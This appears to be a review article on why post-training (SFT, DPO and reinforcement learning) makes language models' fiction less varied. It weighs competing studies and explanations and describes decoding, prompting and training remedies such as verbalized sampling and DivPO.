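| Instruct, stories | 51% | 42% | 37% |
| Think, average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |

For stories, most of the loss of variety came during SFT in both assistants. On average across the 15 tasks, however, Instruct kept more variety through SFT and then lost much of it during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. Think learned from answers by only two models, while Instruct's data drew on more sources, including several OpenAI models.

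That explanation matters less for fiction, where the two assistants were only 7 percentage points apart after SFT, compared with 24 points on average. The comparison is also confounded, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already been trained on the two-model data. Testing the explanation directly would require retraining one model with more varied SFT data and keeping everything else the same.

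Another six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, with rewards for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions. They kept between 97 and 101 per cent of the base model's variety in stories. But GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, chose their stories over the base model's only about half the time, so the training had not improved them. The same judge chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning evidently does not have to reduce the variety of a model's fiction, at least when none of the rewards are for good stories.

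The researchers also tested whether the written reasoning causes the repetition, since a model that plans every story first may keep choosing the same plan. When they made Think answer without reasoning, the variety of its stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, about an eighth of what it had lost. They conclude that removing the reasoning recovers no variety and that the collapse is in the model's weights. This is nearly right for stories but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where removing the reasoning doubled variety from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353.

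The researchers also tested how much of the lost variety came from models giving fewer wrong answers and how much came from correct answers becoming more alike. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. Greater similarity among correct answers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the loss in one coding test and 83 per cent in a test of following instructions. They could not do the same for fiction because a story has no correct answer.

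### Why another study blames DPO

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, had five small models write 50 stories for each of 53 premises from r/WritingPrompts. For all five, the tuned version's stories were less varied than the base version's. In the two models the researchers examined stage by stage, OLMo and OLMo 2, SFT and DPO both reduced variety, while reinforcement learning had little effect. They hold DPO mainly responsible because it caused the steepest drop in two measures that compare the model's stories with human ones, including recall, the share of human stories that fall within the range covered by the model's stories.

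The two studies may disagree partly because of what their base models wrote. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that base models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story, so they gave every version the first 20 tokens of a human story to continue. Karouzos and colleagues don't mention doing this. If some of a base model's 16 answers are lists, comments or gibberish, the answers' embeddings will be far apart. SFT will then seem to remove a lot of variety just by teaching the model to write a story every time.

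There is some evidence that this happened. Karouzos and colleagues also scored the variety of wording from 0 to 1. The base model's stories scored 0.23, while Instruct's scored 0.72 after SFT. A model whose answers differ widely in meaning but keep reusing the same phrases is probably not writing 16 good stories. Li and colleagues supplied at least 40 per cent of each story and compared continuations of the same opening, and they also found only a small loss of style during SFT.

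Temperature may have added to the difference. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, while Peeperkorn and colleagues used 1.0. In the triplet test, low temperatures made the SFT checkpoint's stories much more alike. A setting of 0.6 therefore probably makes SFT appear to reduce variety more than it would at 1.0, and leaves less variety for DPO to remove.

The measures differ too. Recall can fall because a model's stories have become less like human ones, even if they still differ from one another as much as before. If DPO gives every story a polished style that few Reddit users write in, recall will drop. The models also learned from different data at both stages, so each result could be right for the models it covers.

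Even within one study, the answer can depend on how the loss is measured. For Instruct, averaged across 15 tasks, SFT removed 38 per cent of the base model's variety and DPO removed another 23 percentage points. But only 62 per cent was left when DPO began, so DPO removed 37 per cent of what remained, almost the same proportion as SFT.

The studies agree that DPO made stories more alike than they were after SFT, and the triplet test showed the same. How much variety SFT removes remains uncertain, because the answer depends on how one counts the base model's failures.

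### Mixing the base model back in

If the base model still has the missing variety, a program could draw on it while the tuned model writes. Peeperkorn and colleagues call their method for this conformative decoding. Both models read the story so far and give a probability to each possible next token. The program applies top-p, set at 95 per cent, to the tuned model's list and then scores each token that remains:

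score = γ × log(tuned model's probability) + (1 − γ) × log(base model's probability)

The program turns the scores back into probabilities and draws a token. The researchers set γ to 0.5, which gives the models equal weight. They write that a higher γ would increase variety, but in their formula it would give more weight to the tuned model.

Suppose two sisters are quarrelling over a will, and the next word decides what one of them does.

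| Next word | Tuned model | Base model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgave | 90% | 40% | 78% |
| sued | 8% | 35% | 22% |
| poisoned | 2% | 25% | 0% |

The lawsuit becomes almost three times as likely, while the poisoning is ruled out. The first two words reach 95 per cent of the tuned model's probability, so the program drops the rest. If the tuned model had given "forgave" 96 per cent, that would have been the only word left, and the base model could have changed nothing. The method therefore helps least where the tuned model is most certain. The researchers accept this limitation because mixing the models before the cut often produced poor text.

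In their test, stories from the same premise became significantly more varied for four of the five models. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, had lost the least variety in tuning, and its wording became slightly less varied with the method. Precision, the share of a model's stories that fall within the range of human ones, stayed level or rose slightly. Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest and had no human readers judge the stories. The method also requires running two models at once and access to the base model, which users of closed models such as Claude and GPT don't have.

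Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how the model generates text cannot solve the collapse alone. Conformative decoding recovers some variety, but it draws on a second model that never went through the tuning. Someone who has only the tuned model has to rely on prompts.

### When a prompt no longer works

A model that usually writes happy endings may well write a tragic one when asked, as GPT-4 often did with its film plots. An October 2026 study suggests that heavier training can leave a model unable to depart from such a default, even when asked.

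In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied cultural values, not fiction. They trained models to prefer one side of everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and another that puts the group first. At intervals during training, they told the models to answer from one side or the other.

At the start, the models could follow both instructions. As training continued, they increasingly gave the trained answer whichever side the researchers asked for. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and on topics that the training had not covered. Models lost the ability to give the opposing answer later in training when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list, and some that no longer chose it from a list could still argue for it.

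Refusals explained only a small part of this failure. Mostly, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the opposing view. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 a little extra training in matching answers to views, but no practice in following instructions to take a side. Its success rate on both tasks rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while its default answers stayed mostly the same. Training therefore restored an ability that ordinary instructions could no longer bring out.

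If stories behave in the same way, a model trained hard enough towards reconciliation might reconcile its characters even when the user asks for a feud. This is only an analogy, because the researchers made their training one-sided on purpose and say that it does not represent the models people use, whose training combines many aims. To test the idea in fiction, someone could ask each OLMo checkpoint for the same unhappy endings and see whether the success rate falls from one training stage to the next.

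### Counting only usable stories

So far, variety has meant any difference between a model's outputs. The researchers with the strongest evidence against blaming preference tuning reject that definition.

Suppose a base model writes 100 stories, and 20 are usable and all different from one another. The other 80 break off, repeat themselves or make no sense. A tuned version of the model writes 90 usable stories out of 100, but they are of only 30 kinds. The tuned model's usable stories are more repetitive, yet its user gets 30 different ones instead of 20 and discards 10 failures instead of 80.

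Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, built a measure on this idea. For 100 premises from r/WritingPrompts, they had each model write 32 stories per premise. GPT-4.1 mini scored the stories for quality and then scored pairs of them for similarity, with all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The usable difference between two stories is:

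usable difference = quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

A pair of stories scores zero if either story is worthless or if the two are the same. The model's usable variety is the average score over many pairs. Its raw variety is the average of (1 − similarity), without the quality scores.

The researchers report that preference tuning lowers raw variety but raises usable variety above that of both base models and SFT-only models. Their scores for individual models support only half of this. The table gives scores from 0 to 100 for versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on requests without example stories. The SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning rows are from Tulu 3, a set of models that the Allen Institute made from Llama, with one published for each training stage.

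| Version | Quality | Raw variety | Usable variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |
| Meta's own tuned version | 37.3 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Usable variety doubled with SFT and then stayed about the same after DPO, which raised quality by half but cut raw variety by half. The pattern is similar across the four Llama models tested with Tulu tuning, each with three kinds of prompt. Usable variety averages 9.1 for the base models, 16.9 after SFT and 16.9 after DPO. Shypula and colleagues report a significant rise from SFT to DPO for stories, which does not fit these averages, and they do not explain the difference. Meta's own tuned versions scored below their base models in 10 of 12 comparisons.

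The evidence for computer programs is firmer, because one can run a program to check whether it works and whether it does the same thing as another. On 108 open-ended programming tasks, preference-tuned models wrote more duplicates among their working programs than SFT models did. But so many more of their programs worked that they still produced a greater variety of working programs, much as in the invented example.

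For stories, the result depends on GPT-4.1 mini's quality scores being reliable, and other model judges have favoured models' stories over human ones. The formula also gives those scores a lot of weight because quality enters it twice. Doubling every story's quality score would quadruple usable variety, whereas doubling the raw variety would only double it. A model can therefore score well by writing better versions of the same few stories.

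### New phrases are not new plots

A related study also favours the tuned model. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, define originality as the share of a text's short phrases that do not occur in the model's training data. They combine it with a quality score from GPT-4o:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality ÷ (originality + quality)

This average, called the harmonic mean, stays low unless both numbers are reasonably high. Gibberish is original but scores badly, and so does a good passage copied from the training data.

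The researchers gave OLMo-7B the first line of a very simple story and had it write the rest. They also showed the base model five example stories to demonstrate the task. Quality rose from 0.766 for the base model to 0.852 for the version trained with SFT and DPO. Originality, measured on five-word phrases, rose from 0.374 to 0.422. The tuned model also scored higher on both measures when it wrote lines of poetry or solved practical problems with everyday objects.

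This is good evidence that tuning does not simply make a model recite its training data. But it covers only one pair of models, and Padmakumar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which RLHF reduced originality. They suggest the results differ because the earlier researchers checked phrases against a large collection of web text instead of the model's own training data.

The measure also captures little of the sameness across stories, because the researchers collected one story per prompt and compared it with the training data, not with the model's other stories. A model could write the same new story a hundred times, and every copy would score as highly novel.

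### When being predictable is the failure

Some tasks require variety to be done correctly. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model's choices were fairly even, while the tuned versions strongly favoured 7. All of the answers were valid, so the tuned versions did not lose variety by removing mistakes.

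The researchers also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. A player who chose at random would win about 85 per cent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5 per cent of its rounds. Its Tulu version won 53.1 per cent after SFT and 34.9 per cent after DPO, so both stages made it easier to find.

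The test closest to fiction used four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, written by the base model and two tuned models. People compared the poems, and the 15 on each subject were ranked by originality, pleasantness and preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, the most preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none. Its poems also had the worst typical rank for preference, at 10.5 out of 15.

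People's preferences correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). This suggests how training on preferences could reward pleasant writing without rewarding new ideas. But the sample was only 60 poems, and in a contest for the most original poem, a model can win with one remarkable poem and four bad ones.

West and Potts tested many of the same models as Shypula and colleagues, including Llama 3.1 and its Tulu 3 versions. Their findings are compatible. Tuning made the outputs more predictable, and it also made far more of them usable. Their conclusions sound opposed because they disagree about which effect matters more.

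### Which measure suits fiction

A story has to make sense as well as be hard to predict, so random numbers are a poor model for fiction. Shypula and colleagues are right not to count a base model's gibberish as variety. Any study that compares raw outputs from base and tuned models will overstate how much variety tuning removes.

Their formula measures how much a user gains from a fixed number of requests. Counting the different usable stories is a simpler way to measure this, but the result depends on the number of requests. In the invented example, after 100 stories each, the tuned model has produced 30 kinds of usable story and the base model 20. All 20 of the base model's usable stories were different, so another 100 stories would probably include many new kinds. If the tuned model's 90 usable stories were spread evenly over its 30 kinds, it had already produced each kind three times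 and might have few new ones left. After 1,000 stories, the base model could well have produced more kinds than the tuned model.

The number of kinds also doesn't show how often each one appears. If 61 of the tuned model's 90 usable stories were about a lighthouse keeper and the other 29 were all different, there would still be 30 kinds. Two readers who each received one of these stories would both get a lighthouse keeper about 46 per cent of the time. The chance of such a repeat is much closer to what people complain about than the total number of plots a model can produce.

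To test whether tuning makes stories more alike, researchers should use quality only to decide which stories to compare. Once a story is good enough to read, a higher mark for its prose does not make it less like the others. Researchers would remove the failures, take equal numbers of the remaining stories from each version of the model, and measure how similar each version's stories are to one another. People should set a fairly low standard for "good enough", because a strict judge with narrow tastes could throw out the unusual stories along with the bad ones.

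On tasks with checkable answers, both Karouzos et al. and Shypula et al. found that tuned models had less variety among their successful answers. The size of the loss varied greatly from task to task, so we can't infer from these results how large it is for stories. Shypula et al. already have stories from each training stage, so human readers could discard the unusable ones and compare the rest.

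## Why preference tuning could favour the typical story

There are two main explanations for why preference tuning, including DPO, makes a model's stories more alike. One is that the people who rate answers prefer text that feels familiar. The other is that the usual training objective concentrates a model's output on a few answers, whoever the raters are. Both explanations start from the same formula.

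### What preference tuning maximises

In preference tuning, every possible answer has a reward, a number that stands for how much raters like it. Training raises the average reward of the model's answers but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the version saved after SFT:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The distance is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one divides each story's probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over stories the tuned model writes. The distance is zero if the two models are identical. The number β (beta) sets how heavily the distance is penalised. Without a penalty, the model could drift into text that scores well but no reader would want.

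The best solution to this problem has a simple form:

tuned probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the stories add up to one. If β is very large, exp(reward ÷ β) is close to 1 for every story, and the tuned model writes much like the reference model. If β is very small, the probabilities depend almost entirely on the rewards. DPO targets the same objective, as Dierking and colleagues explain.

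### If raters like what is familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias, and add it to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

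The number α (alpha) is the strength of the bias, and zero means that raters don't care how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the solution turns the bias into a power:

tuned probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a story about two quarrelling sisters has three equally good endings. The reference model has them make up 50 per cent of the time, go to court 30 per cent of the time, and part for ever 20 per cent of the time. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The cubes of the three probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by this total gives about 78, 17 and 5 per cent.

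The chance that two readers get the same ending rises from 38 to 64 per cent because the raters prefer the familiar, even though no ending is better than the others. The arithmetic is the same as for lowering the temperature to one third, but applied to whole stories instead of single tokens.

### How strong the bias is

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same request had the same correctness rating. They used two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to measure how predictable each answer was, as an average log probability per token.

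The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model, and neither could plausibly be due to chance. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating when its advantage in predictability was one standard deviation above the average than when it was one below.

The researchers also checked 2,500 pairs from each of four other collections, using five smaller base models. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50. The weakest results, 52 to 56 per cent, came from summaries compared by people. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, another of the four collections, so the psychology of human readers cannot directly explain the bias there.

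This is good evidence that preference data favours predictable text, but not that raters like such text because it is familiar. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and a clearly written one may be both easier to predict and more helpful. The tests also weren't designed around fiction, where raters might value surprise more than they do in a summary.

Applying the measured α to stories is also a problem because the formula uses the probability of a whole story, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. If raters respond to that average, the power becomes 1 + α ÷ (β × number of tokens). For a story of 500 tokens, with α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is only about 1.01, and the sisters' three endings would keep almost the same probabilities as before.

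Tuning would still strongly favour predictable prose. If one story's average log probability per token were 0.4 higher than another's, tuning would increase its probability relative to the other's about tenfold. A bias of the measured size could therefore make a model's wording much more conventional but only slightly favour the most common plot.

### Collapse without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use the same solution to argue, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, that the objective is at fault even if the rewards are fair. The relative probability of two answers changes by a factor of exp(difference in reward ÷ β), so a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability.

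Suppose the raters don't prefer familiar stories, but like the ending in which the sisters part slightly more than the other two, choosing it in 55 of 100 comparisons with either one. In the usual mathematical model of preferences, that ending's reward is then 0.2 higher. If β is 0.05, the factor is exp(4), or about 55.

| Ending | Reference model | Equal quality, raters favour the familiar (power 3) | Unbiased raters slightly prefer the parting |
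|---|---|---|---|
| The sisters make up | 50% | 78% | 4% |
| They go to court | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| They part for ever | 20% | 5% | 93% |

A preference of 55 to 45 has become a near certainty. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the relative probability by about 22,000, so the model effectively gives only one answer. The same mechanism could amplify a slight preference for harmless stories, if Hamilton and Mimno's safe-story conjecture is right.

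In their second case, the answers have equal rewards. The factor is then 1, so the answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model sets 99 per cent of its stories in lighthouses, training will not make other settings more common, even if raters like them just as much.

This second case explains why variety fails to return, but not why it disappears. If raters were unbiased and the endings equally good, the three endings to the sisters' story would stay at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The objective alone can make stories more alike only if their rewards differ. In practice they nearly always do, because a reward model rarely gives two stories exactly the same score.

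*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the model may be unable to produce the ideal mixture of answers with any setting of its parameters. In that case, training with a small β tends towards a model that gives a few reliably acceptable answers. Real training could therefore reduce variety more than the formula suggests.

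By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof correctly shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, but an ending could meet that condition and appear only once in a million stories, too rarely for a reader to notice any added variety.

### Telling the two explanations apart

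Both explanations predict that a weaker penalty will narrow a model's output more. Dierking and colleagues found a similar effect with cultural values, which is consistent with either explanation. In both RLHF and DPO, models trained with a weaker penalty were harder to steer towards the opposing view.

If raters prefer familiar stories, tuning should favour stories that were already likely under the reference model. If the tuning objective is the cause, tuning should instead favour the stories with the highest reward, including ones that used to be rare. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by checking whether the endings that became more common after tuning were already the most likely ones under the reference model.

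The closest existing test measures wording instead of endings. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had the model from each training stage of two families of small models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, write 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They then used the other family's base model to measure how surprising the stories were.

| Writer | Surprise per token after SFT, compared with base | After DPO, compared with base |
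|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

The stories became more predictable during SFT, before either model was trained on preference data, and DPO did not make them any more predictable. This is evidence against typicality bias as the explanation, especially for Zephyr, because its DPO stage used UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in which Zhang and colleagues found the bias. But the test used only ten prompts, and a model from another family may not assign high probability to the same text as the reference model does.

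Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models judge which of two stories was better, because models now do much of the rating once done by people. The OLMo 2 models slightly favoured the more predictable story at every stage of training, while the Zephyr models slightly favoured the less predictable one or showed no preference. Training increased the preference for predictable stories by less than one percentage point in every case, although the data could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most. These small models therefore show little sign of a strong typicality bias, but the experiment included no human raters.

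*One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the style of particular language models, because text by those models is so common in the preference data used to train the reward models. Tuning would then make stories alike by pulling them towards a recognisable chatbot style rather than towards typical human text.

Human taste does not easily explain why Olmo 3's stories became more alike during its DPO stage, because people did not choose the preferred answers. Many of those answers came from the larger of two Qwen models. If that model also writes more predictable text than the smaller one, training on these pairs would favour predictable text, as a biased rater would. Anyone could check this, since the data is public.

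Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage is hard to reconcile with the other explanation, that the training objective itself causes collapse. According to Karouzos and colleagues, this stage used no KL penalty, which should make collapse most severe. Yet the variety of the Think version's stories hardly changed, probably because most of the rewards had nothing to do with fiction. Evidently, even an objective that should cause severe collapse has little effect on stories unless some stories earn higher rewards than others.

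Neither explanation covers the variety that a model loses during SFT, which involves no preferences. Zhang and colleagues found a large loss of this kind when they compared the training stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 on poems. On a scale from 0 to 100, variety was 45.4 for the base model, 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO. DPO roughly halved the remaining variety, but about 70 per cent of the total loss came from SFT. SFT does not have to work this way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model can be either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

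This evidence makes it hard to accept typicality bias as the main cause of repetitive stories, though it may well contribute. A decisive test would train two copies of the same model on human preferences between stories. One copy would learn from the original pairs, and the other from pairs of similar quality, chosen so that the more predictable story won only half the time. If only the first copy's stories became alike, the cause would be the raters' preferences. If both copies' stories did, the cause would be the training objective or the way it was optimised.

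Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on corrected preferences. GX-Chen and colleagues changed the training objective and report more variety with no loss of quality. Their method raises the reward for good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. This would also offset a bias towards familiar text, so the result does not show whether the original objective or that bias caused the lack of variety.

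### Asking for several stories with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with an estimate of its probability. The researchers reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a particular joke when the user asks for one joke but a varied list when the user asks for five with probabilities.

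There is a proof that a prompt asking for a list of answers with their probabilities can recover the variety of the reference model. The proof shows only that a suitable list exists, not that a model will produce it. For US states, the probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave were close to how often each name appears in a large collection of training text. There is no comparable check for stories, because nobody can list all the possible ones.

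The story test used excerpts from books as prompts. Nine models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, wrote 30 stories per prompt with each method at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers used embeddings to measure variety as the average difference in meaning between stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the stories' quality. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Request | Variety | Quality |
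|---|---|---|
| One story | 22.2 | 59.3 |
| One story, then another, and so on | 26.0 | 60.3 |
| Five stories in a list | 29.6 | 56.9 |
| Five stories with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 38.2 | 57.4 |
| The same, over several turns | 36.0 | 59.0 |

Asking models for five stories with a probability for each produced stories that were 56 per cent more varied than asking for one story at a time. About 60 per cent of that gain came from asking for a list, and the rest came from asking for probabilities. All nine models wrote more varied stories when asked for probabilities than when asked for a plain list.

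Quality fell by 2.8 points on average, but the change varied by model. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell from 50.1 to 43.4, while o3's rose slightly, from 70.7 to 71.5. The plain list lowered quality nearly as much on average, so most of the drop seems to come from writing several stories at once. A model judge gave these scores, and such judges have been unreliable on fiction.

For example, given the opening words "Without a goodbye", a model asked for one story at a time began three of them with "Elara vanished. Her side of the bed was cold". With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend who announces by email that he is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

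People also noticed a difference, though a smaller one. Thirty annotators rated how different the plots were in pairs of stories by DeepSeek R1, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 2.74 for single stories, 2.76 for the plain list and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. Each figure comes from only 30 pairs, and most pairs had a single rater. DeepSeek R1 also had the largest increase in variety in the automatic test, from 24.8 to 49.0, so the improvement may be harder to notice with other models.

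Later tests have been less favourable to verbalized sampling. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several methods of increasing variety on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with tasks that included fiction requests from WildChat. They counted variety only among answers that came close to the model's usual quality. A plain request for a list often did better than verbalized sampling and the other existing methods. The researchers suggest that their result differs because they tuned the length of the list and collected up to 512 answers per prompt.

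*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the probabilities helped little on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities using the researchers' own list prompt and 87 per cent when they added probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92 and 94 per cent respectively.

These results suggest that verbalized sampling helps because it asks for a list of stories. When the model writes the second story, the first is in its context, so it can avoid repeating it. This explanation needs no theory about probabilities, so the method's success is weak evidence for typicality bias. It does show that a tuned model can still write stories it rarely produces when asked for one at a time.

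Geng and colleagues use a random number generator, instead of the model's probabilities, to choose among story options. The model first names the decisions that will shape a story, such as its setting and main character. For each decision, it lists several options, and the generator picks one before the model moves on to the next decision. Each choice affects the later options, so the main characters listed for a story set in ancient Rome might be gladiators and plotting senators.

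To reach the same variety on general chat requests, Claude Opus 4.8 needed about a twentieth as many answers with this method as with verbalized sampling. The method also produced kinds of story that the others did not. With this method, Claude wrote several second-person horror stories about a Singapore apartment, while every other method produced only third-person stories for the same request.

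## Training models to write more varied stories

Users can get more varied stories from a finished model by asking for a list of them, but only if they know to ask. If developers changed the training, a plain request for a story could produce a different one each time. Some researchers changed how much each story counts in preference tuning, others changed which pairs of answers the model learns from, and a third group rewarded stories for being unlike others in the same batch. They all used small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

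### Giving unusual stories more weight

Ordinary DPO gives every pair of stories the same weight. If most of the preferred stories follow a familiar line, the model mainly learns that line. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, give a pair more weight when its preferred story is unusual. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

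loss = −w × log σ(β × (gain of the preferred story − gain of the rejected story))

A story's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the SFT model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the preferred story's gain rises relative to the other story's. The weight w is new, and setting it to 1 for every pair gives ordinary DPO.

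To set the weights, the researchers convert all the stories for a prompt into embeddings and measure each story's average distance from the others. They then rescale the distances so that the most typical story gets 0 and the average is 1. For example, four stories with average distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30 get weights of 0, 0.44, 1.33 and 2.22. Each pair takes the weight of its preferred story, so it counts five times as much when that story is the most unusual as when it is the second most typical, and not at all when it is the most typical.

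The training data consisted of 421,330 stories from r/WritingPrompts, and upvotes determined which story in a pair was preferred. At least half of the 95,805 prompts had only two stories. Two stories are equally far from each other, so both get a weight of 1 and the method changes nothing for those prompts.

Chung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new prompts, with four stories for each. They measured variety in meaning and in style, and estimated quality with a model trained to predict upvotes. The quality scores are rough, because the predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the real upvotes. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the other finished assistants scored high on quality and low on variety. The human stories were far more varied but scored lower on quality. The best new model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B weighted for both meaning and style, roughly matched GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1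 on quality. It came close to the human stories in variety of meaning and fell slightly short in variety of style.

One prompt was "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." GPT-4o wrote about a new manager, two new kings and an heir, all of them nervous. The new model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to kill, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a young bear prince facing an arranged marriage. The new model's plots differ from one another, but judging by the published one-line summaries, the couple and the child have little to do with the prompt.

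Much of the advantage over GPT-4o probably comes from the data. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories also wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was shown its earlier stories and told to write something very different. Chung and colleagues suggest that the variety of the human stories may explain this. Preference tuning may therefore reduce variety less when the preferred stories come from many authors than when they come from a few models, as many of OLMo's did.

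The comparison with ordinary DPO is a better test of the weights. Five of the researchers judged sets of four stories for 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They found the new model's set more varied than ordinary DPO's 62 per cent of the time and less varied 26 per cent of the time. They also picked the best story from the new model's set more often, 50 per cent of the time against 34 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance. They found the new model's set more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison, and picked the best story from it 68 per cent of the time and from GPT-4o's 24 per cent of the time.

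The judges agreed almost perfectly on variety in the comparison with GPT-4o, but barely better than chance in the comparison with ordinary DPO (0.12, where 0 is chance), so the extra variety from the weights was evidently hard to see. The judges read 100-word summaries written by Claude, which hide weak prose. In one of the new model's published excerpts, Admiral Elys notices "the admiral's eyes glaze over in horror", although Elys seems to be the only admiral present.

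### Choosing rare winners and common losers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but changes how the training pairs are chosen. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Developers commonly pair the best answer with the worst. The paper's method, DivPO, instead takes one group of answers that score close to the best and another that score close to the worst. The rarest answer in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bad group becomes the rejected one.

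In one test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. Here are four possible lists for "The Eyes of the World", with invented scores.

| List | Quality | Chance that the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| witness, global, gaze, vision, observer | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| amulet, prophecy, mirage, sentinel, ennui | 8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| eyes, world, eye, look, see | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
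| spoon, the, eleven, of, of | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

A setting called ρ (rho) determines how close a list's score must be to the highest or lowest score to count as good or bad, as a percentage of the range of scores. At 30 per cent, the good group contains lists that score 7 or more, and the bad group those that score 3 or less. DivPO therefore teaches the model to prefer the "amulet" list to the "eyes" list. Ordinary DPO would teach it to prefer the "witness" list to the "spoon" list, which mostly strengthens what it already does. DivPO leaves the "witness" list out of its pair, so it neither rewards nor directly penalises this common good answer. It would treat a well-written story about a lighthouse keeper the same way.

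Lanchantin and colleagues started with the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked it for a random character with a first name, a birthplace and a job, it chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was worse, giving about 255 different first names in 10,000 answers, while the best DivPO version gave about 5,200. Averaged over names, cities and jobs, 54.1 per cent of the DivPO version's answers were unique, more than six times the 8.5 per cent for ordinary DPO trained in the same way. The researchers describe this as 45.6 per cent more diverse, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points.

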